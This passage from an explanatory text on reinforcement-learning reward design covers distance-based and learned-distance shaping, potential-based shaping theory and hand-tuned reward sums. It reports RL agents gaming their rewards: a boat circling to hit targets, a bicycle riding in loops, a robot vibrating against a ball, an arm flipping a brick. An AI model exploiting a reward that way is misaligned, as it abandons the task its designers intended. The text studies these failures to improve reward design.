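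The designer needs a map to compute this distance, but only during training. In *High-Speed Vision-Based Flight in Clutter with Safety-Shielded Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2026) trained a drone to fly between obstacles. They used Dijkstra's algorithm to compute the length of the shortest route to the goal from every point on a grid, and rewarded the drone at each step for reducing it. Once trained, the drone flies with a depth camera and its own motion sensors.

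Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *A Prior Knowledge-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning Method*, did something similar for a guidewire, a thin wire that surgeons steer through blood vessels to guide other instruments. Where a vessel bends, correct progress can increase the straight-line distance, and a wrong branch can bring the tip close to the target but leave a vessel wall between them. In simulated liver veins, their method learned faster than conventional ones and steered the wire more directly, with less back-and-forth movement. They also simplified the information given to the agent and added other reward terms, so the change in how distance is measured may not account for all of the gain.

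*Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) reports that at the highest test speed, 9 metres per second, the drone never succeeded when its reward used straight-line distance, but succeeded 43.75% of the time when it used route length. In a more controlled comparison, an agent had to cross a small grid divided by a line with a single opening. The line was a wall in one version and lava, which ended the episode, in the other. The agent had no memory and could see only a window of 7 by 7 or 5 by 5 squares.

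They registered most of their comparisons in advance and changed nothing but the reward. Both distances entered it as potential-based shaping, which leaves the best policies unchanged, so any difference between them should come from learning. These are the average success rates after training, with ten runs behind each figure:

| Task and view | Sparse reward only | With straight-line distance | With route length |
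|---|---|---|---|
| Lava, 7 × 7 | 76% | 61% | 93% |
| Lava, 5 × 5 | 71% | 71% | 89% |
| Wall, 7 × 7 | 100% | 97% | 98% |
| Wall, 5 × 5 | 96% | 93% | 68% |

On the lava task, agents with the sparse reward mostly failed because they never found the opening. A shaping reward based on route length led them to it, but one based on straight-line distance gave no detectable benefit. On the wall task with the wider view, agents already succeeded with the sparse reward, so shaping had no room to improve the results.

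The last row shows that using route length does not completely solve the problem. In three of those ten runs, the agent never learned the task and went in loops until time ran out, which happened in none of the runs with the sparse reward. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested one explanation, a small bonus that the shaping formula gives for each step spent away from the goal. Reversing the bonus did not stop the loops, and the cause is still unknown. With only ten runs per condition, it is also unclear how often such failures would occur.

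### Learning how long the route takes

A grid map works for a drone or a maze, but it is hard to use for a seven-jointed arm pressing a flexible clip into a housing, where the route depends on contact and force. The alternative is to learn the distance from experience, measured as the number of steps needed to get from one state to another. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, calls this temporal distance and describes it as a better measure of an agent's progress than spatial distance.

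The number of steps on the fastest route from one state to another is a *quasimetric*. It is zero from a state to itself, and going through an intermediate state never takes fewer steps than the fastest route. Unlike ordinary distance, it can be different in each direction. For example, pulling a plug out of a tight socket may take fewer steps than pushing it in.

*Learning Goal-Reaching Quasimetric Geometry From Finite-Time Reachability* (Yamada, Pence and Singh, 2026) builds on Quasimetric RL, a 2023 method by Wang and colleagues. Quasimetric RL trains a neural network whose structure guarantees these properties. Training makes the distances between states as large as possible while keeping the distance across each recorded single step at 1 or less.

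For the plug, a recorded chain of 12 steps from the wall to the socket bottom limits the learned distance to at most 12. The chain may combine several recordings that each cover only part of the way. An estimate of 2 would also be within the limit, but training raises the estimate until it reaches the limit. With enough data, the learned distance equals the length of the shortest route.

This last property matters because simpler methods tend to learn how long the recorded journey took. *Multistep Quasimetric Learning for Scalable Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes this about contrastive learning, which trains a network to recognise which states follow one another in the same recording. If the recorded arm wandered for 40 steps before inserting the plug, the learned distance reflects the wandering. That paper also uses a quasimetric network to bring the learned distance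 closer to the length of the best route.

Quasimetric RL constrains distances only along the steps in its data. Yamada and colleagues' version, ReQRL, adds estimates of where the agent could get to in a short sequence of moves and where the walls are. They trained it only on fixed sets of recordings and tested it in simulated mazes. In the largest ant maze, with recordings of long journeys, ReQRL reached the goal in 77% of attempts, compared with 0% for Quasimetric RL and 56% for a later variant. With a simulated humanoid in a large maze and recordings of short segments only, it reached the goal in 89% of attempts, compared with 3% for Quasimetric RL and 63% for the later variant.

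These are large gains over earlier learned distances, but other recent methods that don't use quasimetrics did about as well overall. None of the tested agents trained on straight-line distance, so the results don't show how much the learned distance improves on it. ReQRL uses its learned distance as a value function to choose between actions, not as a reward.

*ChronoSRL* (2026) checks a learned distance more directly, by comparing it with the number of steps the agent then needed to reach the goal. In its hardest ant maze, the two had a rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 would mean the same order. The learned distance also followed the remaining steps in another maze, where the goal lay behind a wall. But when the researchers removed the part of the training that pushes states apart, it followed the straight-line distance instead. A learned distance can therefore have the same problem as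 straight-line distance, and a designer would need to check for it.

Similar problems can arise when an agent plans with a learned model of the world that represents each state as a long list of numbers. According to *Time-to-Goal* (2026), the straight-line distance between two such lists can be a weak guide far from the goal, because a state 50 steps away may look about as distant as one 60 steps away. The paper trains the model on pairs of states so that the state fewer steps from the goal is also closer in straight-line distance, by at least a fixed margin. *TimeRewarder* (2025) learns from videos to estimate how much time separates two frames, and rewards a robot for each step that looks like forward progress. It adds a sparse success signal so that finishing the task is rewarded separately from appearing to approach it.

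All of these methods depend on what the recordings contain. If no recording shows a plug going through the opening, no chain of recorded steps connects the outside of the socket to the bottom. The training objective of Quasimetric RL then has nothing to keep the distance small, so the distance becomes large from everywhere outside and provides little information about which way the arm should move. The plug has to be inserted at least once, by a person or a machine, before the distance can guide the arm there.

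## Rewards that can be collected again and again, and potential-based shaping

A penalty for distance from the goal can lead a robot arm to keep a plug pressed against a wall, because the arm loses reward for as long as it is away from the goal. Designers often reward the agent each time it makes progress toward the goal instead. The behavior it learns then depends on how much reward it loses when it moves back.

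Suppose a plug hangs 10 cm above the bottom of a socket with no wall in the way, and the arm can move it 1 cm per step for up to 100 steps. To reward progress, the designer gives the arm 1 for every centimetre it moves the plug towards the bottom, with no penalty for moving it away. Reaching the bottom ends the episode and gives a bonus of 10. Going straight in earns 10 + 10 = 20, whereas moving the plug down and up by a centimetre for all 100 steps earns 50, because every downward step is rewarded even though the plug gets no closer overall.

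A larger bonus helps less than one might expect. An arm that moves the plug up and down for 90 steps and then goes in earns 45 + 10 + 10 = 65. With a bonus of 1,000 it would certainly go in eventually, but the delay would still be worth 45. Discounting helps if it is heavy enough. With γ at 0.9, going straight in is worth 10.4, and moving up and down forever is worth only 5.3. With γ at 0.99, the figures are about 19 and 50. (In the socket example, heavy discounting had the opposite effect and made waiting at the wall the best behaviour.)

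### A bicycle, a football robot and a boat

Randløv and Alstrøm ran into this problem with their simulated bicycle. In their first experiments they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal and did not punish it for riding away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. *Policy invariant explicit shaping* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2021) quotes their remark that the reward function rewarded this behaviour. If the reward was proportional to the distance gained, each lap of a circle with a 50-metre radius would have brought the agent a reward for 100 metres of progress, with no penalty for the ride back.

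The lecture slides *Shaping* (Parr, 2024) give a slightly different version of the story, in which the extra reward is for balancing and the bicycle circles because turning towards the goal risks a fall. That could happen too, but Randløv and Alstrøm attribute the circling to the lack of a penalty for riding away from the goal.

Parr also describes a football-playing robot with a reward for scoring and an additional one for getting the ball. The robot "vibrates" against the ball, touching it over and over, and never tries to score. Parr gives no measurements, but if, for example, the reward were 0.1 for a touch and 1 for a goal, eleven touches would give more reward than a goal.

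The boat example is better documented. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a video game that most people would think is about finishing a boat race quickly. OpenAI had put the game in an internal benchmark for racing games, assuming that the score reflected this aim. But players score by hitting targets along the route, not by advancing around the course. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it circled and knocked over three targets repeatedly, reaching each one just as it reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, its average score was 20% higher than that of human players. The search had worked, since the agent had found a better way to score than racing.

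### When every step pays

An agent can also collect reward repeatedly by staying where it is. Suppose the arm earns 10 minus the plug's distance from the bottom, in centimetres, at every step. Going straight in from 10 cm earns 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55, plus the bonus of 10, for a total of 65. Stopping 1 cm short earns 45 over the first nine steps and then 9 per step for the remaining 91, for a total of 864. The arm therefore earns more by hovering just above the bottom than by going straight in, because it stops receiving reward once it finishes.

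Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, note that a constant positive reward per step encourages an agent to make the episode last as long as possible, whatever the task. This suits an agent that has to balance a pole. For insertion, a constant penalty per step is the natural choice, as it was for the maze robot, but it also encourages the agent to end the episode by failing. If dropping the plug ends the episode, an arm that rarely succeeds may get the highest return by dropping it immediately.

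### Charging for retreat

The obvious way to stop the plug from collecting reward by moving up and down is to subtract 1 for every centimetre it loses. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) illustrates this fix with four positions in a row and a goal beyond the last one. Each move has a reward of −1, and reaching the goal has a reward of 100. If every move to the right earns an extra 3, a move right gives 2 and a move left gives −1, so the agent can gain 1 each time it goes back and forth, without limit. Klassen then assigns the four positions values of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and adds the change in value to the reward for each move. A move right still gives 2, but a move left now gives −4, so going back and forth loses 2, as it did without shaping.

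A number of this kind, one for each state, is a *potential*, written Φ(s). With discounting, the plain change in potential would leave a small profit, because the charge for going back comes a step later than the pay for going forward and so counts for less. With γ at 0.9, a gain of 1 followed by a loss of 1 is worth 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. *Potential-based shaping* corrects for this by discounting the potential of the state the agent arrives in:

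F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent trains on the task reward plus F. Over an episode, the discounted shaping rewards collapse like a telescope. For three steps, from s₀ to s₃, they are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, both times multiplied by the same power of γ, so the two cancel. After N steps only γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀) is left. The second term depends only on the starting state, so it is the same whatever the agent does. The first term tends to zero if the episode goes on forever, and it is zero if the designer sets the potential of the final state to zero. The shaping then adds the same amount, −Φ(s₀), to the return of every possible behaviour, so their ranking does not change.

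With discounting, a loop can still produce reward, but this reward is part of a fixed total that the agent collects early. Let Φ be minus the distance in centimetres, so Φ starts at −10, and let γ be 0.9. Moving down to 9 cm earns 0.9 × (−9) + 10 = 1.9, and moving back up earns 0.9 × (−10) + 9 = 0, so the loop earns 1.9. The discounted shaping rewards always add up to 10 in the end, whatever the arm does, so only 0.81 × 10 = 8.1 is left after the loop.

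### Why the best actions stay the same

This result comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, who traced several well-known bugs in shaping to rewards that lacked the potential-based form. Klassen goes through a proof that shows what shaping does to each individual action. Let Q*(s, a) be the return expected from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. It equals the expected reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state:

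Q*(s, a) = E[R + γ max Q*(s′, a′)]

Here E is the average over whatever might happen next, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. Now subtract Φ(s) from both sides. On the right, also add γΦ(s′) and take it away again inside the maximum, which changes nothing:

Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))]

The first three terms in the brackets are the shaped reward, so the equation has the same form as the original, with the shaped reward in place of R and Q* − Φ in place of Q*. Since only the true values satisfy such an equation, the value of each action under the shaped reward is its old value minus Φ(s). This subtracts the same amount from every action's value in a given state, so the best action doesn't change. The same identity holds for policies that are not optimal, so a nearly optimal policy under the shaped reward is also nearly optimal for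 the task.

The proof works for any potential, but it also suggests a good one. If Φ(s) is the best return that the agent could get from s, the best action in each state has an expected shaped reward of zero and every worse action has a negative one, so the agent can judge an action after a single step. Nobody knows these returns in advance, but a rough estimate may do. In one of Ng and colleagues' tests, which Klassen summarises, an agent has to collect four numbered flags in order and then reach a goal. Their potential is

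Φ(s) = −t × (5 − n − 0.5)/5

where n is the number of subgoals completed and t is an estimate of the steps needed to reach the goal. If t is 40, each new flag raises the potential by 8. This is a subgoal reward, the kind of addition that Sutton and Barto warn about, but the agent cannot earn more by collecting the same flag again.

### The sense in which no other form will do

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Unless the designer knows something more about the environment, any change to the reward other than potential-based shaping or multiplying all rewards by a positive number may make a bad policy optimal.

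The reason is easiest to see without discounting. If a shaping reward is not a difference of potentials, an agent can collect different amounts of it on two routes between the same states. Suppose the left-hand route gives 3 more than the right-hand one. In a task whose own reward is 2 higher on the right-hand route, the shaping would make the agent go left.

Other shaping rewards can also be harmless. For example, a bonus of 0.001 per centimetre is unlikely to change the best behaviour if success is worth 1,000 and an episode lasts 100 steps. But the designer has to check this for each task, which is unnecessary with potential-based shaping.

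### What happens when the episode ends

The derivation requires the final state's potential to be zero, a condition that is easy to overlook. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two final states. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. From a state with a potential of zero, entering the first gives a shaped reward of 1,000γ and entering the second gives 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the first whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

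Leaving out the shaping reward on the last step doesn't solve this, because the same difference can exist between the states just before the two endings. Grześ instead sets the potential to zero wherever an episode ends, so the last step cancels all the earlier shaping. This also applies when an episode runs out of time. A plug still outside the socket at that point must count as having zero potential, although the same position keeps its usual potential when the arm only passes through it.

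The rule also explains why a constant reward per step makes an agent put off finishing. Müller and Kudenko observe that adding a constant c to every reward is the same as using a constant potential of c/(γ − 1). For c = 1 and γ = 0.9, this potential is −10, and each ordinary step earns 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1. But if the final potential is zero, the last step earns 10, which equals the discounted sum of an endless series of ones. If a designer gives 1 per step and simply stops at the end, the agent doesn't get this final reward, so it has a reason to keep going.

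### The wrong discount, and no task reward

The γ in the shaping term has to be the one the agent uses. Parr notes that people sometimes skip it and use Φ(s′) − Φ(s). This can be written as

Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′)

The part in brackets is correct shaping. The remainder rewards the agent at every step for being in a state with a high potential. If Φ is minus the straight-line distance, the remainder is a scaled-down version of the previous section's distance penalty, one tenth the size when γ is 0.9.

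That can be enough to make stalling the best policy again. In the socket example, a plug waiting at the wall earns 0 because its distance doesn't change, while the detour has a return of about −0.14, even with a reward of 1 for success on the twelfth step. With the correct formula, waiting forever is worth 2 and the detour is worth 2.31. The difference is the discounted reward for success.

The shaping also has to be added to a task reward, and the theorem preserves whatever that reward asks for. If the success condition has a tolerance so loose that a plug outside the wall satisfies it, pressing against the wall remains the best policy under any potential. If the designer leaves the task reward out, all behaviours have the same return and the agent has no reason to prefer one to another. (Agents sometimes do learn from a difference of potentials alone, but then something must have broken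 the conditions. Without discounting or a final zero, for instance, the return is the last potential minus the first, which rewards ending up close to the goal.)

DeepMind (2020) describes the targets in CoastRunners as a shaping reward that was not potential-based and therefore changed the optimal policy. This explains why the boat circles, but making the reward potential-based would not be a complete fix. If the game's designers turned the target points into a potential, the boat would gain nothing by circling, but it would also have no reason to finish the race, so somebody would still have to write a reward for finishing.

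### Shaping as a set of starting values

Potential-based shaping is equivalent to giving the agent a first guess at the values, as Sutton and Barto recommend. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2011, originally published in 2003) proves this by comparing two Q-learning agents. One starts with some initial values and receives shaping rewards in addition to the task reward. The other receives only the task reward, but its initial value for every action in a state is higher by Φ(s). If both agents have the same experiences, every update changes their estimates by the same amount.

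A single update shows why. Suppose state A has a potential of 3, state B has a potential of 5, and γ is 0.9. Both agents move from A to B, receive no task reward, and correct half of the error in their estimates at each update. The first agent's estimates all start at 0. Its shaping reward is 0.9 × 5 − 3 = 1.5, so its estimate for the move rises by 0.75. The second agent's estimate starts at 3 and its target is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. The error is again 1.5, so this estimate also rises by 0.75, to 3.75.

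The second agent's estimates in state A stay higher by 3 for every action. The usual ways of choosing an action depend only on the differences between estimates, so the two agents behave identically. Wiewiora concludes that an agent with a table of values might as well use the potential as its initial values and skip the shaping rewards. The equivalence assumes such a table and a potential that never changes. Wiewiora thinks shaping may still have an advantage when states are continuous, because a potential can use details of the state that the agent's representation leaves out.

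The equivalence also shows how shaping can slow learning. Wiewiora points to earlier work on goal-reaching tasks. If the initial values are too low, the time the agent needs to first reach the goal may grow exponentially with the size of the problem. If they are too high and the environment is deterministic, the time grows only polynomially, because each action the agent tries turns out worse than expected, so it tries others.

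### Why the plug can still stall

The theorem guarantees that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, but not that an agent will find it. Suppose the plug is against the outside of the wall, Φ is minus the straight-line distance, γ is 0.9 and the shaping formula is correct. Staying there earns 0.9 × (−2) + 2 = 0.2 per step, while raising the plug by a centimetre earns about −0.01. An agent whose estimates start at zero will soon prefer to stay, although insertion has the higher return. It is therefore still stuck in the same place, even though the reward is no longer misspecified.

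Laud (2004), in *Theory and Application of Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, defines the *reward horizon* as the delay between an action and the point at which the agent can estimate the action's value accurately. Laud argues that shaping speeds up learning by shortening this delay. For the plug, a potential based on route length gives a much shorter horizon than one based on straight-line distance, although both preserve the best policy.

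Müller and Kudenko ask how a designer can make a given potential more useful without changing which states it favours. They start from the first update, when all estimates have the same initial value Q₀. An action becomes more attractive if its shaped reward is above (1 − γ)Q₀ and less attractive if it is below. When Q₀ is zero, only the sign of the reward matters, and the sign depends on a constant that seems irrelevant. These are the shaping rewards for a plug 2 cm from the bottom, with γ at 0.9:

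| Plug's next position | Φ = −distance | Φ = 10 − distance |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 cm (retreat) | +0.02 | −0.98 |
| 2 cm (stay) | +0.20 | −0.80 |
| 1.5 cm (advance) | +0.65 | −0.35 |
| 1 cm (advance) | +1.10 | +0.10 |

The two potentials rank all positions identically, but the negative one rewards a small retreat and the positive one penalizes a small advance. Müller and Kudenko show that any continuous potential produces some error of this kind. An offset of 2 would give every row the right sign (zero for staying), but only for a plug that starts 2 cm away.

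Their grid-world example shows how much an agent's initial value estimates can matter. The agent had to cross a 25-by-25 grid. Its potential was the true optimal values, which should be the best possible guidance. When its estimates started at 1 or −1, it had not settled on a good policy after 100,000 steps. Starting at zero worked quickly but remained unreliable for a while, because untried actions looked as good as the best ones. Starting 0.01 away from zero, so that the best actions were slightly underestimated, solved that problem.

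Setting initial values precisely is hard with a neural network, so Müller and Kudenko instead add a constant to the potential to cancel the effect of Q₀ and of the ordinary reward per step. If each ordinary step gives a reward of −1, Q₀ is zero and γ is 0.9, the constant is −10, which adds 1 to the reward for each of those steps. They tested the method on grid worlds and two standard control problems, balancing a pole and driving an underpowered car up a hill.

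The constant cannot apply to final states, because their potential must remain zero. In this example, the last step therefore earns an extra 10 however the episode ends, so the agent may at first seek any ending. For this reason, Müller and Kudenko consider the method less suitable for short episodes and for tasks where some endings are much better than others, and insertion has both of these features.

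The size of the potential matters for a similar reason. With a potential of 10 − distance, a plug 1 cm from the bottom has a potential of 9. If the reward for success is 1, the shaped reward for the final step is 1 − 9 = −8. The long-run values are correct, but the first successful insertion looks like a serious mistake to an untrained agent. Müller and Kudenko show that the potential should stay between 0 and 1 when success gives a reward of 1, other steps give none, and the estimates start at zero. Dividing this potential by 10 would make the shaped reward for the last step +0.1.

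### Potentials that change during training

A designer may want to improve the potential while the agent learns. Behboudian and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, explain that the guarantee can still hold if the shaping reward is γΦₜ₊₁(s′) − Φₜ(s), where Φₜ is the potential at time t. After discounting, the potential added when the agent enters a state is still subtracted when it leaves, so the sum telescopes as before. However, Müller and Kudenko point out that Wiewiora's equivalence no longer holds, because no set of initial values can replace a potential that keeps changing.

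One method used this to turn arbitrary advice into a potential. An expert might give +1 for every move right or down in a grid, and the agent would learn a potential whose shaping rewards reproduced the advice. Its inventors believed that the best policy would stay the same if the potential started at zero, but Behboudian and colleagues proved that it could change and confirmed this in experiments. The potential depended on the action as well as the state, so it lowered the values of different actions by different amounts. The agent has to add those amounts back before comparing actions, but the method added back only the initial potential, which was zero. After Behboudian and colleagues corrected this, good advice no longer sped up learning.

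One proposal is to let advice influence the agent's choice of actions directly and gradually reduce that influence to zero, leaving the reward unchanged. In experiments, this sped up learning when the advice was good, and the agent still reached the best policy when the advice was misleading.

*Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) gives a method for converting rewards that an agent generates for itself, such as exploration bonuses for reaching unfamiliar states, into a potential-based form. In two small grid environments, the conversion kept the agent from settling on a worse policy and sometimes sped up training.

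Modern training systems add complications that the original theorem does not cover. Many agents store their experiences and learn from them repeatedly. If the potential has changed in the meantime, the agent may combine an old reward for entering a state with a new penalty for leaving it, and the two will not cancel. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* compares twelve families of adaptive methods and examines when the guarantees still hold under stored experience, learned value estimates and automatic reward rescaling. How quickly a shaping signal can change without making the learner unstable is still an open question.

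## Hand-tuned sums of reward terms

Designers rarely write dense rewards as potentials. Most use a weighted sum of terms for things they want more or less of, such as speed, smoothness or collisions. Such a sum isn't guaranteed to preserve the task's best policy, so the designer has to train an agent and watch what it does.

### Fourteen terms for a walking robot

*Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026) describes a four-legged robot that learned to walk in simulation and then walked in the real world. Its reward has five positive terms and nine penalties, including these:

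| Term | What it measures | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Gait | Whether the legs move in the intended rhythm | 10 |
| Linear velocity | How closely the robot follows the commanded speed | 5 |
| Body orientation | Tilt of the body | −5 |
| Action smoothness | Change in the commands from one step to the next | −1.5 |
| Joint torque | Effort of the motors | −0.0005 |
| Foot force | Sum of the squared forces on the feet | −0.00002 |

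The velocity term is an exponential that shrinks as the error grows. A robot moving at exactly the commanded speed earns 5 per step, and one that is off by a metre per second earns about 1.8.

The weights are hard to compare because the terms have different units. The weight for gait is 500,000 times the weight for foot force, but the forces are measured in newtons and squared. If two feet each press down with 80 newtons, the squared forces add up to 12,800 and the penalty is about 0.26. If force were measured in kilonewtons, the same penalty would need a weight of −20.

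Only two of the fourteen terms, for linear and angular velocity, measure whether the robot goes where its operator tells it to. The others describe a way of walking or protect the hardware. A designer may want some of these for their own sake, so the sum mixes the intended objective with shaping and doesn't show which terms belong to each. For a humanoid robot, *SSR* (2026) sorts its reward terms into groups for locomotion, foot placement and style, and gives the groups weights of 1, 0.25 and 0.2 in addition to the weights on the terms within them.

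Designers can't derive such numbers from the task, so they usually find them by trial and error, as Sutton and Barto describe. Knox and colleagues asked the teams behind published driving rewards how they had designed them, and all eight that answered said they had used trial and error.

### The brick that turned over

Each term is a proxy for part of the task, and an agent may find a way to earn the reward without doing that part. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated arm to pick up a Lego brick and stack it on another, with 7.5 seconds for each attempt. Agents rewarded only for stacked bricks learned nothing, so the researchers also rewarded earlier stages of the task. At each time step, the agent earned up to 0.125 for bringing its fingers to the brick, 0.25 for holding it at least 3 cm above the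 table, up to 0.5 for carrying it towards the other brick, and 1 when the bricks were stacked.

They ran into several unexpected failures while designing these terms. In one, the agent flipped the brick because the grasping reward used the wrong reference point on it. If the reward depends on the height of the brick's underside, for example, the agent can raise that point by turning the brick over. Changing the weights would not help, because a larger reward for grasping would only make flipping more attractive. In another, the agent grasped the brick in a way unsuitable for stacking, which earned as much reward as a good grip.

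Sometimes the agent held the brick and never stacked it, because it would lose the grasping reward before it received the stacking reward. With the values above, an arm holding the brick just over the other one earns nearly 0.5 per step. If placing the brick takes five steps with no reward, the agent loses about 2.5 and then earns 0.5 more per step than before. Stacking is ahead after five further steps, so it gives the highest total reward if enough time is left, but the agent has to go through the five unrewarded steps to discover this.

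Agents rewarded only for grasping and stacking learned to grasp, but slowly. Adding a reward for reaching the brick made them learn to grasp sooner, but they still did not learn to stack. They learned to stack only with the complete set of terms, which included rewards that rose smoothly as the fingers and then the brick approached their targets.

### Penalties that are too high or too low

The weights can be wrong even if every term measures the right thing. In *Trajectory First*, Braun, Auddy and Toussaint (2025) studied a robot arm that had to press a button. Robot rewards usually include a collision penalty, since without one the arm learns unsafe movements. When the researchers raised this penalty sharply, agents trained with an existing method stopped touching anything, including the button, and ended with returns near zero.

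The researchers' own method worked better with the same reward. It first searches over complete arm movements, then trains the agents partly on the best ones it finds. These agents all pressed the button and earned much higher returns, so pressing the button still scored higher than keeping away from it. The heavy penalty had caused the other agents' search to fail, because an untrained arm bumps into things many times before it presses a button properly, and the penalty for each bump trains it to stay away.

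In research on driving, penalties for crashing have tended to be too low. Knox and colleagues examined ten of the 19 papers they reviewed in more detail. For nine of the ten, they could estimate the return for a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination and the return for a car that stays parked. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the drive that crashed a higher return.

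Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, explain how this can happen when an obstacle blocks the road. Suppose the car loses 1 point for every second it waits and 100 points for a crash, which ends the episode. If the obstacle stays for more than 100 seconds, crashing into it scores higher than waiting. They point out that a collision penalty is hard to interpret by itself because its effect depends on the size of the other terms. In many of the rewards they reviewed, the penalty is also the same for a slow scrape as for hitting a pedestrian at high speed.

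Knox and colleagues also calculated how much risk each reward tolerates. They looked for the probability of success, p, at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return:

return(parked) = p × return(success) + (1 − p) × return(crash)

Suppose staying parked scores 0, a successful 10 km trip scores 100 and a trip that ends in a crash scores −900. Driving and staying parked then have the same expected score when p, the probability of a successful trip, is 0.9, or nine successful trips for every crash. Since the crash happens halfway through its trip, the car covers 95 km per crash. Any car that averages more than this scores higher by driving than by staying parked.

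None of the nine rewards required a car to be safer than a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17, by the researchers' rough estimate of how often such a driver crashes. Even the strictest would accept about 2,000 times as many crashes. (One of the nine came from a paper on a racing video game, where real-world safety is beside the point.)

A designer who raises the penalty may run into the problem of the button-pressing arm. A car that crashes often will correctly learn that driving is too dangerous, and then it never gets the practice it needs to improve. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a policy that can already drive, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the car improves. Their comparison of crashing with parking is also useful on its own, because a designer can do it with only arithmetic before training anything.

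### Thirty experts and a hungry agent

The driving papers show finished rewards but not how people arrived at them. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, watched 30 people design one. The participants came from four US research universities, and most were PhD students. All of them had used reinforcement learning in research or had passed a course that covered it in depth. (In a separate survey of 24 practitioners, 92% said they had used trial and error for their latest reward.)

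Each participant had an hour to train an agent in a version of the grid world from Singh and colleagues' experiment. The goal was for the agent to eat as often as possible, but it could eat only when it wasn't thirsty. Participants chose the reward, which again consisted of four numbers, as well as the learning algorithm and its settings. Those who placed in the top ten earned a $10 bonus.

A reward of 1 for every step without hunger, and 0 otherwise, would have worked with any of the available algorithms, but 97% of the participants shaped their reward. Sixteen of the 30 submitted a reward for which the policy that maximised it was not the best policy for eating. Most of these mistakes appeared only in some layouts. The number of sound rewards fell from 25 when food and water were in neighbouring corners to 14 when they were in opposite corners. The layout changed at random each time a participant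 trained an agent, and participants tried about four different rewards on average, so they could easily have missed the difficult layouts.

One participant reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best, being both was worst, and avoiding thirst mattered more than avoiding hunger. They therefore set the reward to 1 for neither, 0.3 for hunger alone, −0.35 for thirst alone and −1 for both. The best policy under this reward is to stand at the water and drink forever, even though the reward sounds sensible.

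A rough calculation shows why. The agent has a 10% chance of getting thirsty at each step, so if it stays at the water it earns about 0.9 × 0.3 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.17 per step. Suppose the food is nine steps away, the greatest distance in the smaller of Booth and colleagues' two grids. On a successful trip, the agent earns 0.3 per step on the way there, 1 per step for about ten steps of eating, and −1 per step on the thirsty walk back. That adds up to 3.7 over 28 steps, or 0.13 per step. Most trips go worse, because the agent has a 61% chance of getting thirsty before it reaches the food.

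The participant had ranked the situations correctly but had not considered how the rewards would add up over time. Booth and colleagues found that 83% of participants ranked situations this way, while only 30% mentioned accumulation. They identified this as the main cause of the faulty rewards.

### Weights that suit one learner

Designers who tune a reward by trial and error test it with a particular algorithm, settings and length of training. Booth and colleagues measured how well the results carry over to other settings. They trained Q-learning agents on 5,196 rewards for the same task, ranked the rewards by how often the agents ate, and repeated this with different settings. They compared the rankings using a rank correlation, which is 0 when two rankings are unrelated.

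When they changed the discount factor γ, the correlation was between 0.04 and 0.12. Some disagreement is natural, because γ affects which behaviour has the highest return. But the correlation was only 0.11 when they changed the learning rate, which sets how far each new experience moves the agent's estimates and does not affect which behaviour is best.

They then compared how 107 rewards that the participants had tried ranked under four algorithms. The correlations between the algorithms' rankings ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. With one of these rewards, agents were free of hunger for about 232,000 of a million training steps under one algorithm and for 107 steps under another. For the two algorithms whose rankings agreed most, the best reward was the one given simply for not being hungry.

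Booth and colleagues also report that 15 of 22 participants overfitted their rewards, by which they mean that a reward the participant had tried and rejected did much better than the final one with at least one of three standard algorithms. This is a weak test, because participants only had to do well with the algorithm they had chosen, so the comparison of rankings is stronger evidence. When researchers tune a reward with their own algorithm and then use it to compare that algorithm with others, overfitting gives their own an advantage.

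Knox and colleagues suspect that designers often tune a reward in short runs and then train the final agent for longer. Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) show in *RHYVE* why this could mislead designers. At several points while training an agent on a simulated robot task involving a cabinet, they saved the agent and briefly trained copies of it on different rewards. Early in training, the comparisons were unstable or favoured a dense reward, but later they consistently favoured a reward closer to the task itself.

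Agents that trained on the dense reward for a short warm-up and then switched to the later reward had an average final success rate of 16% over eight runs, compared with 2% for agents that used the later reward throughout. With a warm-up twice as long, the rate was 9%. The runs varied a lot, and Wu and colleagues found no schedule that suited every set of rewards.

### More capable agents

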